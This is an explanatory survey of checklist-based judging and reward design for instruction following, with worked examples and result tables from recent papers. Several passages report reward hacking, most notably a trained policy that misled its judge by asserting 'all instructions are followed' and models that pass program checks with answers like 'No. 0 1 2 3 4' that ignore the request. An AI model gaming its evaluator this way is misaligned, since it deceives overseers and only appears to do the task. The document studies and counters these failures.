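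The judges differed much less in best-of-N selection than their correlations suggest. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions with eight responses each and had 15 judges choose the best response to each instruction. Without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash's choices met 85.4% of the constraints on average, Skywork's met 81.7% and those of the prompted Llama 3.1 8B met 79.6%. IF-RewardBench predicted the order of the judges on this task better than the older benchmarks did, partly because the same procedure produced the labels for both. This is still a reason to prefer IF-RewardBench when choosing a judge for instructions with many requirements.

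## Checking constraints one by one instead of choosing a winner

A judge that names a winner has to find the constraints, check them and decide how much each one matters, all in a single verdict. A developer can separate these jobs:

1. Split the instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, one for each constraint.
2. Check each item with a program if possible, and otherwise with a judge.
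3. Add up the results for each response.
4. Compare the responses as a whole only on what the checklist leaves out, such as clarity.

Wen and colleagues found that prompted judges rank responses better with a checklist. Many papers call the checklist a rubric, particularly when it also covers qualities the prompt doesn't mention.

### Equal scores from different failures

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. Use at most 20 words, avoid the word 'scatter' and end with a question." Response A has 22 words: "Sunlight has many colours. Air bounces the blue part around the sky, so the sky looks blue. What colour is a sunset?" Response B has exactly 20: "Air molecules deflect short wavelengths far more than long ones, so diffuse skylight is predominantly blue. Why are sunsets red?"

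| Constraint | Checked by | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 words | Program | No | Yes |
| No "scatter" | Program | Yes | Yes |
| Ends with a question | Program | Yes | Yes |
| A six-year-old can follow it | Judge | Yes | No |

Each response meets three of the four constraints, so adding up the results gives a tie. Most parents would probably choose A, since two extra words matter less than an explanation the child can't follow. Someone filling a card with room for 20 words would choose B. The tie comes from giving every constraint the same weight. The yes-or-no check also doesn't measure how badly a response fails, so 200 words would count the same as 22.

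Unequal weights can break the tie. If clarity to a child has a weight of 0.4 and the other constraints have 0.2 each, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. But the prompt doesn't supply these weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) accept a winner only if it wins under every set of weights the developer allows. A's lead is the weight on clarity minus the weight on the word limit. If each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the lead ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 and the pair is undecided. If the developer instead allows 0.4–0.5 for clarity and 0.1–0.3 for the word limit, A leads by at least 0.1 and wins.

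If the developer knows only that every constraint matters, a response wins only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more, as in IF-RewardBench. If responses A and B each meet a constraint that the other breaks, they are incomparable rather than equal. A program should record incomparable and equal pairs separately, because an incomparable pair can't be settled without deciding which constraints matter more. Two responses with identical checklist results may still differ in quality, since one may be better written.

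A program should also combine the results for each criterion into a verdict, since a few lines of code can do this without error. Pan and colleagues gave six prompted models, with reasoning turned off, the correct result for each criterion and told them to call conflicting pairs undecided, without inventing weights or counting a majority. The models were right on every pair where one response dominated or the results were identical, but on 1,345 conflicting pairs they named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same response in both orders, that response led on more criteria, which matches the majority rule the prompt had forbidden. With reasoning turned on, three models made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments.

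A judge can combine its checks correctly and still disagree with people. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to human ratings of separate criteria in the MultiPref dataset. When the ratings came from the same person who made the overall choice, the rule contradicted that choice in 0.6% of cases. When it used the average of other people's ratings, it did so in 28.8%. People disagree about whether a response meets a subjective criterion, so the checks can cause more error than the rule that combines them.

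### What programs can check

Researchers call a constraint "hard" if a simple program can check it and "soft" if checking it requires understanding the text. Length, required or forbidden words and most formats are hard constraints, while tone, style and suitability for an audience are soft. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of check on pairs whose worse response broke only hard or only soft constraints. Both judges were general models prompted to check constraints.

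| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Programs for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some figures are far below 50%, presumably because equal scores count as errors. The judge was especially poor at checking length and keywords, probably because language models are bad at counting.

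A program's check can also be too shallow. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. A program that checked whether the text was Spanish gave full marks to a jumble of several languages, while a prompted judge gave it zero. The paper's method averages the two scores, which limits such mistakes. Averaging makes less sense for a word limit, because a judge that miscounts would pull the score away from the program's correct result.

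### How well judges verify a single constraint

On each checklist item, a judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by failing a response that met the constraint. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations. They paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks, then had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write one response that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Four prompted judges checked the responses.

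| Prompted judge | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.9% | 1.3% |

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of constraints. If GPT-oss-120B checks four constraints that a response has met, and its errors are independent, it marks all four as met only 61% of the time. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, though, because Canaverde and colleagues inspected only part of the data by hand, and some responses written to satisfy a constraint may have failed to do so.

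Judges will probably miss more violations in ordinary responses, where violations are less obvious than deliberate ones. The benchmark also excludes constraints on which three judges often disagreed, such as "write a creative response", and those three are among the four judges in the table. Wen and colleagues used ordinary responses and kept subjective constraints, and they found that the main weakness was missed violations.

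Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that weak judges are too lenient. They compared prompted judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on ordinary responses to science and medical questions. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini passed a criterion that the majority rejected in 19.8% of all checks, and rejected one that the majority passed in 4.4%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. They also sorted 53,000 wrongly passed criteria from training runs by cause. In 36% the response met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match.

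Many of these errors are avoidable if each item covers only one requirement. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, a model did this better when it first saw responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, these checklists scored 90% for keeping to one requirement per item, compared with 68% for checklists written from the instruction alone.

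Training also makes a model better at checking constraints. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to do this, first on experts' written verdicts and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the experts' yes-or-no labels. Its agreement with people (F1 score) rose from 0.515 with prompting alone to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.723 with prompting alone.

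### Turning the checks into a reward

Developers combine the checks into a reward in several ways. In *AdvancedIF*, a response gets 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. VerIF gives one pass or fail for all the hard constraints and another for all the soft ones, then averages the two. RewardAgent, described in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), adds the share of hard constraints met and a factuality score to the score of a trained scalar reward model. The table shows these rewards for the two explanations written for a six-year-old, where s is the scalar model's score. It leaves out the factuality score because both explanations are accurate.

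| Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of constraints met | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All or nothing (*AdvancedIF*) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of hard and soft (VerIF) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scalar score plus hard constraints (RewardAgent) | s(A) + 0.67 | s(B) + 1 |

Only RewardAgent can separate A from B, and A wins if its scalar score is more than 0.33 higher than B's. That threshold depends on the scale of the scalar model's scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix to any natural unit, so a developer who swaps in another scalar model should readjust the weights.

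RewardAgent's constraint checks greatly improved accuracy on pairs where the worse response broke just one constraint. ArmoRM, the scalar model, was right on 59.5% of these pairs by itself, and RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini writing the checking programs, was right on 78.0%. Over all 444 pairs in the test, removing the constraint checks lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%.

VerIF supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Starting from a supervised version of Tulu 3, training raised the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met from 68.4% to 84.5%, and the score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, from 63 to 72. Training on the program checks alone raised IFEval to 74.7% but lowered CFBench to 59. The main run used a prompted QwQ-32B as the judge, running on eight GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter judge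 trained on QwQ's verdicts needed only one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval and 70 on CFBench.

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from their trained judge. The share of responses that met every constraint in their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. At first, the model learned to mislead the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed", so the researchers added a checklist item that forbids such claims.

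They also report that the all-or-nothing reward beat a reward for the share of constraints met, 58.1% to 53.6%. The benchmark uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours that reward. The share-based reward did better on multi-turn conversations (64.4% to 56.4%) but much worse on single-turn instructions (49.8% to 66.4%). They report 55.7% for a half-and-half mixture of the two, but its three category scores average only 52.8%.

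*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compares checklists with trained scalar models for labelling preference pairs. Each method picked the better response in pairs written by Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, which was then trained on those choices with DPO. The checklist method used Qwen2.5-72B as a prompted judge, along with programs for the items they could check, and weighted the items by importance. The last two columns give win rates against a baseline model, adjusted for style or length.

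| Source of labels | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench, requirements met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B, trained scalar | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B, trained scalar | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklist and programs | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

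The checklist gave the best results on constraints, while the older Skywork model did best on general chat. On RewardBench, the checklist scores picked winners less accurately than both scalar models in safety and reasoning. Checklists therefore add something scalar models lack, but the paper's title overstates the results.

### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the request

A model can pass a program's check without doing the task. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality on a request that called for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

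Their October 2026 study tested whether training makes this worse. They trained five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a method from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) in which the reward is the share of constraints that programs mark as met. A prompted GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) |
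|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program checks | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Part of the fall in quality could come from following the constraints, since a 20-word explanation has less room for detail. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model satisfied the same constraints both before and after training, so training on the checks had made the answers themselves worse. However, a model produced the ratings, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

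CALIF, the corrected reward, uses the model as it was before training to estimate whether a response still addresses the request. It computes the average log-probability per token that this model gives the response when it sees the request without the constraints. Two responses that the model wrote before training set the bounds, one written with the constraints (the lower bound) and one without (the upper bound). The reward then depends on where the new response falls:

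- Below the lower bound, it gets the ordinary reward from the program checks.
- Between the bounds, it gets the ordinary reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper bound, it gets nothing.

Suppose the bounds are −1.6 and −0.9. A response that meets every constraint gets 1.1 if it is at −1.2 and 1.0 if it is at −5. A response at −0.5 gets 0 because very probable text is often repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded high probability directly, responses from the smallest model more than tripled in length and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

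CALIF gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction to preserve quality. It still improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three broader instruction-following benchmarks, while training on program checks alone did so in 14.

Yoon and colleagues tried to protect quality by giving the 0.1 bonus to responses that a prompted judge scored above its average rating. The judge was either the untrained policy or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

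| Policy | Source of bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Policy as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Policy as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Training with CALIF led to more satisfied constraints, while training with the larger judge led to better answers for both policies. The judges had an advantage on quality because they rated responses with the same prompt as the final evaluation. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no judge during training. These results don't give a developer who already runs a strong judge a clear reason to replace it.

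A checklist covers only the qualities someone listed, so the problem remains when judges replace programs. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with a strong judge applying checklists, judges with the checklist preferred the trained policies, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policies' answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) similarly reports that training on summed criteria for medical consultations raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.

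### Choosing a method

A checklist suits prompts with explicit constraints but can make judgments worse on other prompts. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges on RewardBench 2 with and without criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone.

| Prompted judge | Criteria written by | Constraints | Safety | Average of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
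| Qwen3-8B | – | 30.0% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B, trained | 39.4% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 45.0% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.7% | 60.9% | 68.7% |

The criteria improved the judges' scores on constraints but lowered them on safety every time. The constraint scores come from only 60 prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When criteria misled a judge, the most common reasons were that they left out the difference between the responses or were too rigid.

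For a prompt without explicit constraints, a developer should use an overall comparison, preferably by a judge tested on similar prompts. If all the constraints are hard, the developer should use programs to find the responses that obey them, then use an overall comparison to choose among those responses. Soft constraints need a judge that checks them one at a time, and the developer should measure how often that judge misses violations in ordinary responses.

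If each response breaks a different constraint, the developer can rank the constraints in advance or ask a person to decide. An overall comparison can also settle the pair, but the developer should record that the result didn't come from the checklist.

In reinforcement learning, it is safest to use the checks to reward obedience and a scalar model, a judge or CALIF to protect the rest of the answer. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a total checklist score can rise while some of its parts fall, so a developer should track each part separately. At regular intervals, a judge that hasn't seen the checklist should also compare the policy's answers with those of the original model. If the judge starts to prefer the original model's answers, the developer should stop training and look for what the checklist is missing.
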